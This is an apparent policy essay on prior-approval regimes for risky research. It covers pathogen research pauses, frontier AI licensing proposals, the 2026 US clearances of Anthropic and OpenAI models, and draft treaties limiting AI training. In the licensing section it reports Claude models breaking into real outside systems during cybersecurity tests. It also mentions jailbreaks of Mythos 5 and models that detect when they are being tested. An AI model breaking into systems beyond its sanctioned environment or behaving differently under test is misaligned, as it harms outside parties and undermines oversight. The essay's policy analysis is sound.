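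In 2003, members of Congress and a conservative group questioned the value of NIH grants on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed the scientists involved for *The Chilling Effect* (2008), and 82 replied. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four had changed careers or moved to more secure jobs. About one in ten felt more committed to the work.

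This was political criticism rather than prior review, and the people who replied may have been those it upset most. The result still suggests that an enforcer relying on written applications could see fewer alarming ones without any fall in dangerous work, because rewording an application is far easier than changing the experiment.

### Harms that nobody could have observed

The benefits of review are even harder to measure than its drawbacks. They are easiest to measure in research on people, because injured volunteers can be identified and have medical records. Investigators could in principle compare injuries in similar studies under stricter and looser review boards. For research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, the main benefit is preventing one, which is hard to measure because a pandemic probably would not have happened even without review.

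In 2014 Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on enhanced flu viruses in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of such work. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied in 2015 that his own work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 3 million.

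The 2014 pause stopped 11 projects for about 38 months, or 35 laboratory-years if each project meant one laboratory working full time. If each laboratory-year carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a pandemic, the pause had about a 3.4 per cent chance of preventing one. Even on this alarming estimate, there would probably have been no pandemic without the pause, so it cannot show whose risk estimate was right. Yet Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply that the pause saved between 70,000 and 49 million lives on average, while Fouchier's imply that it saved practically none.

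New Zealand has somewhat better evidence because species it keeps out have invaded other countries, where ecologists can study their effects, but this isn't possible for an organism that nobody has made.

Laboratory accidents are more promising to count than pandemics because they are far more common, and a change in their frequency would show up within years. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) called for basic research on these accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, after their firm assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function work for the NIH. An enforcer could require every laboratory, including those whose work needs no approval, to report spills, infections and equipment failures. It would then know how often containment fails, but it would still have to estimate what a particular organism would do after escaping.

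## Frontier AI: licensing proposals and the United States clearances of 2026

Frontier AI is one of the few kinds of novel research that an authority could realistically license one project at a time, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models. Training takes months and fills data centres that are hard to hide, and the companies already test their models before release. Researchers have proposed licensing frontier AI since at least 2023. In June 2026 the United States government began deciding when companies could release particular models, although no statute required them to get its permission.

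### Where a licence could apply

To train a language model, a developer runs large amounts of text through a program and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A government could require a licence before the developer trains a model, uses it in its own business, or releases it to the public.

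*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early case for licences. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would need the licences. Under the paper's version of a release licence, a developer must meet a set of safety standards before offering a model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.

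Licensing a model only at release may be too late, however, because thieves could steal the weights earlier. Employees and paid testers also use models during development, and a company might sell a model's output without ever releasing the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest adding a licence to train. It could require the developer to protect the weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before training starts. American law already has a similar rule for experimental aircraft, which nobody may test without a special certificate.

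Testing a model can be dangerous even before its release. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites recent hacking incidents of this kind as a reason for Congress to regulate. A licence that covered only release would not have applied to such tests, and an authority that demanded more evidence of safety would have led to more testing.

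Anderljung and colleagues thought that only the riskiest work would justify licences, and that for the models of 2023 the burden of licensing might outweigh the danger.

### An approval procedure modelled on aircraft

The most detailed procedure comes from Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, who adapts the way American regulators certify new types of aircraft. It has five steps:

1. The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Below 10^26 arithmetical operations, the project normally needs no further approval.
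2. Above that level, the developer applies for permission to train. The application describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training.
3. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. Together they also draw up a list of requirements for this particular model and a plan of experiments to check each one.
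4. The developer runs the experiments. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them, and a board of officials and independent experts decides whether the model meets every requirement.
5. The approval states how the developer may use the model, and every other use is illegal. The regulator continues to inspect and can suspend or revoke the approval.

The developer bears the burden of proof throughout. No project can move to the next step until the regulator approves, so a failure to answer has the same effect as a refusal.

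The predictions are the most original part. If a developer predicts that its half-trained model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of hacking problems and the model solves 70 per cent, the developer must revise its later predictions and may have to tighten security. The board could halt a training run if the model matched the best existing ones after only a third of its training and was likely to improve much further. Developers would have reason to predict honestly, because a high estimate would commit them to expensive security and a low one would risk a pause.

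Testing a partly trained model gives the authority a warning that it could not get from the chemist's application to make a self-copying polymer, because there is no half-made polymer to test. But the method relies on dangerous abilities growing gradually enough for a test to catch them. Salvador notes that some abilities have appeared abruptly, and that current methods may not predict when the next ones will appear.

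Internal use is harder to police than release. Under the procedure, approval could be limited to use by trusted employees, with fewer requirements on matters such as bias. But a company could also use a trained model internally without telling anyone, and there would be no customers to notice. Salvador considers this one of the main enforcement problems and recommends better ways to track computation and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

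### Computation as a novelty trigger

A computation threshold is a novelty trigger that a developer can check with a calculator. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

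and falls below the 10^26 threshold. One with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^26 and exceeds it. The developer knows the figure before training starts, and inspectors can compare it with the chips and electricity the company buys. This is far clearer than the trigger in the American pathogen policy, which depends on experts' judgement.

However, the threshold measures size, which is only a rough guide to novelty or danger. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same ability with less computation. Salvador points out that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in two years and no longer need review. Cheaper chips would meanwhile push many ordinary models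 over the threshold.

Salvador would let the regulator call in smaller projects with "unique or novel features", such as a new design. This would catch some models that a threshold misses, but it would also bring back the disagreements about novelty that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

The alternative is a definition relative to today's best models, which the Center for American Progress calls a moving benchmark. This definition cannot go out of date, but a model that needs a licence in March might not need one in December, after a better model has appeared, even though it could still do the same harm. Dropping the requirement is reasonable if the danger is hacking and defenders have spent those months repairing their software, but it makes no sense if the danger is help with a weapon against which there is still no defence.

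A relative definition also works poorly before training, because a developer does not yet know how capable the model will be or what competitors will release in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues combine the two approaches. They want to regulate models that could advance the state of the art, and suggest using a large amount of training computation as a first test for identifying them.

### Reasons to require a licence

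Developers may not know what their own models can do. According to Salvador, chain of thought, a technique that gets a model to write out its reasoning, improved models that people were already using. An authority that tested those models a month before the technique appeared would have underestimated them. This supports outside scrutiny, but it supports checks after release at least as much as approval beforehand.

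Liability deters a large AI company more than it deters a small laboratory. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a court could in principle collect a great deal from it. But a pandemic could do more damage than even Anthropic could pay for, and it would be difficult to prove which model had helped the culprit. A start-up with little money would be almost as hard to deter as a small laboratory.

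The best argument for a licence is that some releases are irreversible. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, people can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep the model indefinitely. In economic models of approval, prior testing is the better policy when nobody can withdraw a product, so the case for licensing the publication of weights is much stronger than the case for licensing online services.

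The small number of applicants also helps. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. A reviewer who stops 30 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones would stop about three harmless models for each dangerous one caught. If only one model in 2,000 is dangerous, that figure rises to about 330, still far below the nearly 17,000 in the earlier example of a million novel projects. Nobody knows the true share, but frontier AI could be a much better candidate for default-deny than novel research in general.

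### Tests and competitors

A licence needs a standard that a model can meet or fail. American aviation rules require, for example, that a twin-engined aircraft can climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent at a certain stage of take-off, and that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes. Even so, regulators added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft. AI has no comparable body of rules. Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, and the full list to cover all serious dangers, but acknowledges that a very specific list could miss something important and give a false sense of safety. That risk is greater with models that can detect when they are being tested.

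In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several ways in which the comparison between AI and drugs fits badly. The regulated product is hard to define because other companies keep modifying and building on a model. The harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond the product's users. Carpenter and Ezell left open the option of requiring approval, but argued that governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. In their account, deep uncertainty is a reason for caution about licensing as well as about AI, because regulators cannot design trials for harms they cannot identify.

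In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues considered whether governments could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warned that a rule may miss the harm it is meant to prevent or conflict with another goal. For example, licensing might make models safer but leave fewer companies able to produce them.

Suppose an application costs $30 million in tests, lawyers and security. That is 0.3% of the annual AI spending of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 30% of the budget of a newcomer with $100 million. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, which a global enforcer could not provide. The enforcer could exempt small companies instead, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's budget.

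Large companies' motives for supporting licensing are therefore unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that his company favoured licences with risk assessment before release. He may have been worried about the technology, about competitors, or both. In 2026 OpenAI itself needed permission.

### From Mythos to the June export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected users. The Center for American Progress describes this as the start of a process that led to President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order set up a framework for voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models. It kept American law default-permit on paper, stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

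A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to its account of the episode. The two shared the same underlying model, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded that evening by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

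The government was concerned that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the order reportedly followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried about access from China.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter contained no specific details, and that the company believed the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

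Anthropic also argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so the government's apparent standard would stop nearly all new releases. If that is right, the standard would work like New Zealand's approval scheme for recreational drugs, whose requirements nobody could meet. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by statute.

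In the weeks before release, Anthropic had worked with American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers on Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. This testing had evidently not settled whether the model was acceptable, and three days of public use reopened the question. As with drugs, an authority that reviews models in advance still needs a way to withdraw them and a fair procedure for deciding when to do so.

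The government lifted the controls in stages. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities examine its future frontier models for weaknesses before release. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could help address the lack of an agreed test.

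### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 on 26 June. After showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days after the planned release, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

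Neither company liked case-by-case decisions. In late June, both were pressing the administration to write down a procedure for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

The administration did write one, but kept it secret. On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials showed it to selected technology companies that month and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy strengthens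 the largest companies, because everyone else has to guess the rules.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download. This would spare many smaller developers the cost of review and so weaken the complaint about incumbents. The exemption may do little harm while these models remain less capable than the best closed ones, but the case for prior review is strongest for them because theirs is the only kind of release that nobody can withdraw.

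CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the framework was still unpublished. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether a developer could also share a model with foreign governments. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable, so a restriction on sharing could remove a second opinion.

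### Approval without a law

The events of 2026 show that a government can create something close to a default-deny regime without passing a law or even announcing the regime. The government needs a power that can hurt a company, a willingness to use that power once, and other companies that notice. The wording of the June order gave developers little protection, since officials restricted two models ten days after the president signed it.

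The four parts of a default rule were all unclear. Outsiders did not know what kind of novelty triggered the controls. The government did not publish its evidence for the June order, so in practice Anthropic had to persuade officials that its models were acceptable. The government had no deadline to answer, and OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. The controls mainly affected release, but they also affected internal use because they covered foreign employees.

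The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually allied with Democrats, emphasises the risk of political abuse. The Defense Department had already named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. With secret rules, officials could punish such a company, favour a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it is impossible to tell a legitimate action from a political one when the rules are secret, which is a good reason to publish them.

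It is unclear how much OpenAI acted out of fear, since it may also have shared the government's concerns or wanted good relations for other reasons. But Altman said the company had planned an open launch, so the request did change the timing.

The case provides very little evidence of how informal approval affects safety or innovation. No one can observe what attackers would have done with Fable during its 19 days offline, or with GPT-5.6 during its 12-day delay. The delays were short compared with the 38-month pause on American virus research. As with the drugs that companies never submitted, a larger loss might come from models that companies weaken, postpone or never train because they cannot predict the government's response. The case also covers only two companies over one summer, which is too little to separate the effects of informal approval from those of this administration and its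 quarrel with Anthropic.

### What the main laws and bills would do

Legislators have mostly stopped short of a full licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing in a 2023 framework, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 instead directs the Department of Energy to test advanced systems, defined by the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that deploys such a system without taking part in the programme faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a system must meet to pass, and leaves Congress to decide later what should follow from the results. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee.

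The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, is closer to default-permit with a strong power of withdrawal. A large developer would have to file a statement of its ownership and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model, but would not have to wait for approval. It would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would examine internal use as well as release and report at least every six months.

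The government could intervene only if the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the Secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model. The Secretary would have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A restriction would therefore end if officials did nothing, whereas under Salvador's procedure it would continue.

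The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping control. The word "foreseeable" excludes the unrecognised dangers that default-deny is supposed to guard against. The assessors would also have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, which a global enforcer would not do.

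Another clause would make these emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems to be a response to the June export controls, but it would not prevent the government from imposing similar ones again. Officials could give a different security reason and argue that the clause did not apply. They could also use a provisional order, which courts could not normally review until a final order replaced it. Fable was offline for 19 days, well within the 45-day limit.

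The 10^26 threshold is also flawed because the bill lets officials raise it but not lower it. They could exclude ordinary models as computation gets cheaper, but could not include dangerous models that need less computation. The Center for American Progress calls this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address the problem.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also lets developers release general-purpose models without permission. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission has been able to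 enforce them since August 2026, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

| Text or practice | Novelty trigger | Condition for release | If officials do nothing | Closest default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's scheme, 2024 | 10^26 operations, or novel features | Approval at every step | The model stays unreleased | Deny |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Taking part in government tests | Unclear, since the bill sets no pass mark | Between the two |
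| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large companies | Filing and publishing information | The release goes ahead | Permit, with emergency withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | Notice, testing and risk reduction | The release goes ahead | Permit, with duties |
| American practice, summer 2026 | Unpublished | Informal clearance | GPT-5.6 stayed in limited preview | Deny, in practice |

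All four texts use computation to decide which models need attention, but only Salvador's requires an official to approve each model. So American practice in the summer of 2026 was stricter in one respect than any of these laws and bills, and it had none of their deadlines, published standards or rights of appeal.

### Public opinion

Americans tend to support advance approval in polls. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems beforehand, as the FDA does with drugs, and an April 2023 poll in which 70 per cent did. Chatbots became widely known between the two dates, but the polls were separate, so some of the increase may come from different questions.

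Later polls found similar caution. In 2025 Gallup reported that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. This amounts to support for default-deny with the burden of proof on the developer, though it concerns systems far more powerful than most respondents had used.

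Such answers are weak evidence of what people think about particular laws. Comparing an AI regulator with the FDA encourages people to think of a familiar agency with published procedures, and the questions seldom mention the harm a delay might do. The polls also predate the clearances of 2026, so they cannot show whether people who want an FDA for AI would accept approval by private request under rules the public cannot read.

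## Draft treaties and the effect of having only one authority

The American clearances of 2026 affected two companies in one country. No treaty gives any authority similar power over the whole world, but researchers have drafted some that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest of these drafts. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They think the halt might have to last decades.

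The draft covers only AI, so its authority would have a narrower job than the global enforcer. But it also has to address work that nobody has done before, and it does so in more detail than any other proposal.

### Three bands of training

The draft divides the training of AI models by the number of arithmetical operations it takes:

- **Below 10^22 operations,** anyone may train a model without telling the authority.
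- **From 10^22 to 10^24,** the developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, then wait for written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site.
- **Above 10^24,** training is illegal.

A lower ceiling of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models, because people have downloaded many of these models and no one can recall them.

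The ban would start at a level of computation that developers have already exceeded. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a substitute and set the limit low.

The middle band also starts low, at 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing power, could perform that many in about a week. Renting them for that long would have cost less than $10,000 in 2025. Many university groups and small companies would therefore need approval from two governments.

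This band is almost purely default-deny. The inspectors have no deadline, so a project stays forbidden if they do not answer, and either of them can refuse it. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. However, for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, the authority's technical body can presume that projects deserve approval or let them exceed the upper limit under supervision.

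### The approved list and the research ban

Even an approved project in the middle band may use only methods on a list that the technical body keeps. A developer who invents a new training algorithm cannot use it at this scale until the body adds it to the list, even if the resulting model would be harmless. This restriction applies without anyone having to judge whether the algorithm is dangerous.

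Ranum recommended this approach for computer networks. It suits the draft because the draft aims to keep AI methods roughly as they are, whereas a similar list of approved reactions would end most chemistry. The list also helps inspectors detect forbidden research, since an unlisted method in a developer's code probably came from it.

The draft restricts research because better methods would make its limits on computation ineffective, as they would any such limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold, the ratio between the draft's two limits, in about 4.2 years. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

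The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training on scattered computers, the manufacture of AI chips and the design of more efficient chips. The technical body sorts this research into controlled work, which it monitors, and prohibited work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

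| Activity | Rule in the draft | Closest default |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 operations | Free | Permit |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24, with listed methods | Written approval from both inspectors | Deny |
| The same, with an unlisted method | Forbidden until the method is on the list | Deny, because of novelty alone |
| Training above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions | Prohibition |
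| Research on particular applications | Free | Permit |
| Research in the restricted fields | Monitored or banned | Permit, with a list of dangers |

The last row is less permissive than it looks, because its list largely describes results, such as a large gain in what models can do. A researcher can't always recognise these in advance, as they could the items on an ordinary list, such as uranium enrichment. A hospital team could start a permitted project on reading X-rays and find a much cheaper way to train any model, and its work would then become restricted. The draft provides for secure channels to report and contain such accidental discoveries.

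Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. This is a default-deny rule for ideas, and American courts have never settled whether it is constitutional.

### Who can change the rules

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, which would decide by consensus. The technical body could adjust the limits on computation, the approved list and the boundaries of restricted research, but either country could veto a change. The council could also amend the agreement itself without a vote by the other signatories.

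These rules make the initial limits very hard to change. One superpower could keep them in place for everybody, out of caution if they turned out to be far too strict or out of recklessness if they turned out to be too loose. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may change the limits alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

A treaty's length works like a silence rule for the whole regime, because it determines what happens if governments do nothing. The draft has no end date, so its restrictions would continue. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large AI clusters. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons was to last 15 years unless the parties extended it, and either could leave with six months' notice. An end date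 would force governments to reconsider a mistaken ban, but it would also let the protection lapse when they were quarrelling, which may be when they most needed it.

### Experiments too small to see

An authority can inspect a large data centre, but much AI research needs very little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations used in training two leading open models and estimated what the original experiments had required. About half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. The original transformer was developed on hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100, and its experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, or 1/250 of the level at which the draft requires approval.

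Scher (2026) concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a cluster of eight such chips is "effectively undetectable". The draft would require owners to declare only clusters of more than 16 chips, so its inspectors could miss half of these innovations even if everybody obeyed the chip rules.

This may exaggerate the difficulty. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The computation used to develop new methods has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. But researchers with few chips would learn to use them better. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek reported training its model with about an eleventh of the chip-hours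 that Meta used for a comparable one, and on weaker chips, although some people doubt the figure.

When nobody can see the experiments, an approval rule mostly affects people who are willing to apply. Scher acknowledges that registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental violations. Registration would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, since a researcher who bypassed the system could not claim to have misunderstood the rules.

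A ban could achieve most of what the draft's supporters want even if some researchers evaded it, because a law can discourage work that it cannot detect. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and loss of investment would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 5 per cent and the rate of progress fell in proportion, the hundredfold improvement that would have taken 4.2 years would take about 84 years.

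The same ban would do much less to prevent a disaster from the chemist's self-copying polymer. AI methods improve through thousands of contributions, so removing most of the contributors slows progress. But a single flask of the polymer might be enough to start a disaster. If 1,000 laboratories would have made one without the ban, and the ban cut that effort to 5 per cent, 50 laboratories would still make one.

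### What monitoring would require

The most promising check is to inspect the code running on big clusters for unfamiliar methods, which the authority can do if it knows where nearly all of those clusters are. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually want a big cluster. The group could invent a method in secret but would struggle to use it. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem because they would escape this check too.

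Finding the small experiments themselves would take much more. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, undercover operations, interviews, international search warrants and software that watches researchers' work computers. AI tools could read all the code at the riskiest organisations and alert a person only when something looked forbidden. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a determined authority could watch a large share of them. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

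If methods kept improving, home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous research. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. In chemistry and biology, enforcement would be closer to Bostrom's system of wearable cameras, because a dangerous experiment may need only common equipment.

Watching people would also become less useful if AI systems did the research. The draft lets companies keep running their existing models because the models of 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. The authority would then have to monitor what models were working on as well as who was training them.

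Another weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each could still use its spies and satellites. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version, Scher (2025) had already named the research ban as a weak point because compliance looked so hard to check.

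Monitoring may also get harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which two countries agree to pause but computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, on top of joint safety research, extends that to about 32 months. The draft tries to slow the growth in computing power by restricting chip research and allowing limits on chip production, but Gan's figures are still far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

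### Prohibition by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, and their types and amounts fit those purposes. A new nerve agent is therefore already illegal as a weapon when someone invents it. The treaty doesn't require chemists to get permission before inventing a new painkiller.

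The convention also has lists, which are mainly used to decide where inspectors look. According to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions*, chemicals are placed on three schedules based on their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness. Inspectors can also visit plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals. The strictest controls apply to Schedule 1, which covers high-risk substances with little or no legitimate use. The WTO's *International Export Regulations and Controls* explains that countries may transfer these only to other members of the convention.

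The lists have been slow to change. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but Schedule 1 did not include them when the convention took effect. In March 2018 attackers used one against a former Russian spy in England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing such agents that October, and Russia at first objected. Members agreed in November 2019. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that this was the first update to the schedules in the treaty's history. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

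The ban on chemical weapons depends on purpose, so using Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before it was listed. A global enforcer could likewise ban developing any technology for mass destruction. This would cover weapons not yet recognised, which a list cannot do, and would leave nearly all novel research unrestricted.

A rule about purpose would do nothing about accidents, however, and prior approval makes most sense for preventing those. The chemist wants to make cheap medicines, and the companies that train AI models do not intend to destroy anything. Inspectors also cannot observe purpose, so they have to infer it from amounts and equipment. The draft AI treaty presumes a forbidden aim whenever a developer exceeds the limits without permission, which in practice turns a rule about purpose into one about scale.

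### What a single authority changes

With several authorities, a scientist refused by one country may get permission from another. Suppose each country's reviewers refuse 5 per cent of harmless projects and 30 per cent of dangerous ones, their mistakes are independent, and scientists can work wherever they get permission.

| Countries that could approve a project | Harmless projects blocked everywhere | Dangerous projects blocked everywhere |
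|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.2% |

A single authority is much better at stopping dangerous work because researchers it refuses have nowhere else to go, not because its reviewers are wiser. For the same reason, its false refusals are final. In practice, the differences between one authority and several would be smaller than this suggests, since most scientists cannot easily move and experts in different countries often share the same blind spots.

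A single authority would also relieve the pressure on reviewers to approve projects, because its refusals would apply to competitors too. If one country refuses a project alone, a rival may complete it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier AI development by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving.

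The AI draft would leave some rivalry in place, because it gives American and Chinese inspectors a veto over each other's projects. A Chinese inspector could refuse an American medical model for commercial reasons and claim to be acting out of caution. The threat of retaliation would limit this, but it might also lead each side to approve the other's doubtful projects in exchange for approval of its own.

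A single worldwide authority would make it much harder to learn from regulatory mistakes. Researchers could estimate the losses from American drug rules and stem-cell limits because other countries had allowed the work. If a worldwide authority had refused those drugs, patients everywhere would have gone without them and no one could have measured the loss. Harmful drugs approved by mistake would also reach everyone at once, with no foreign warning like the one Americans had about thalidomide.

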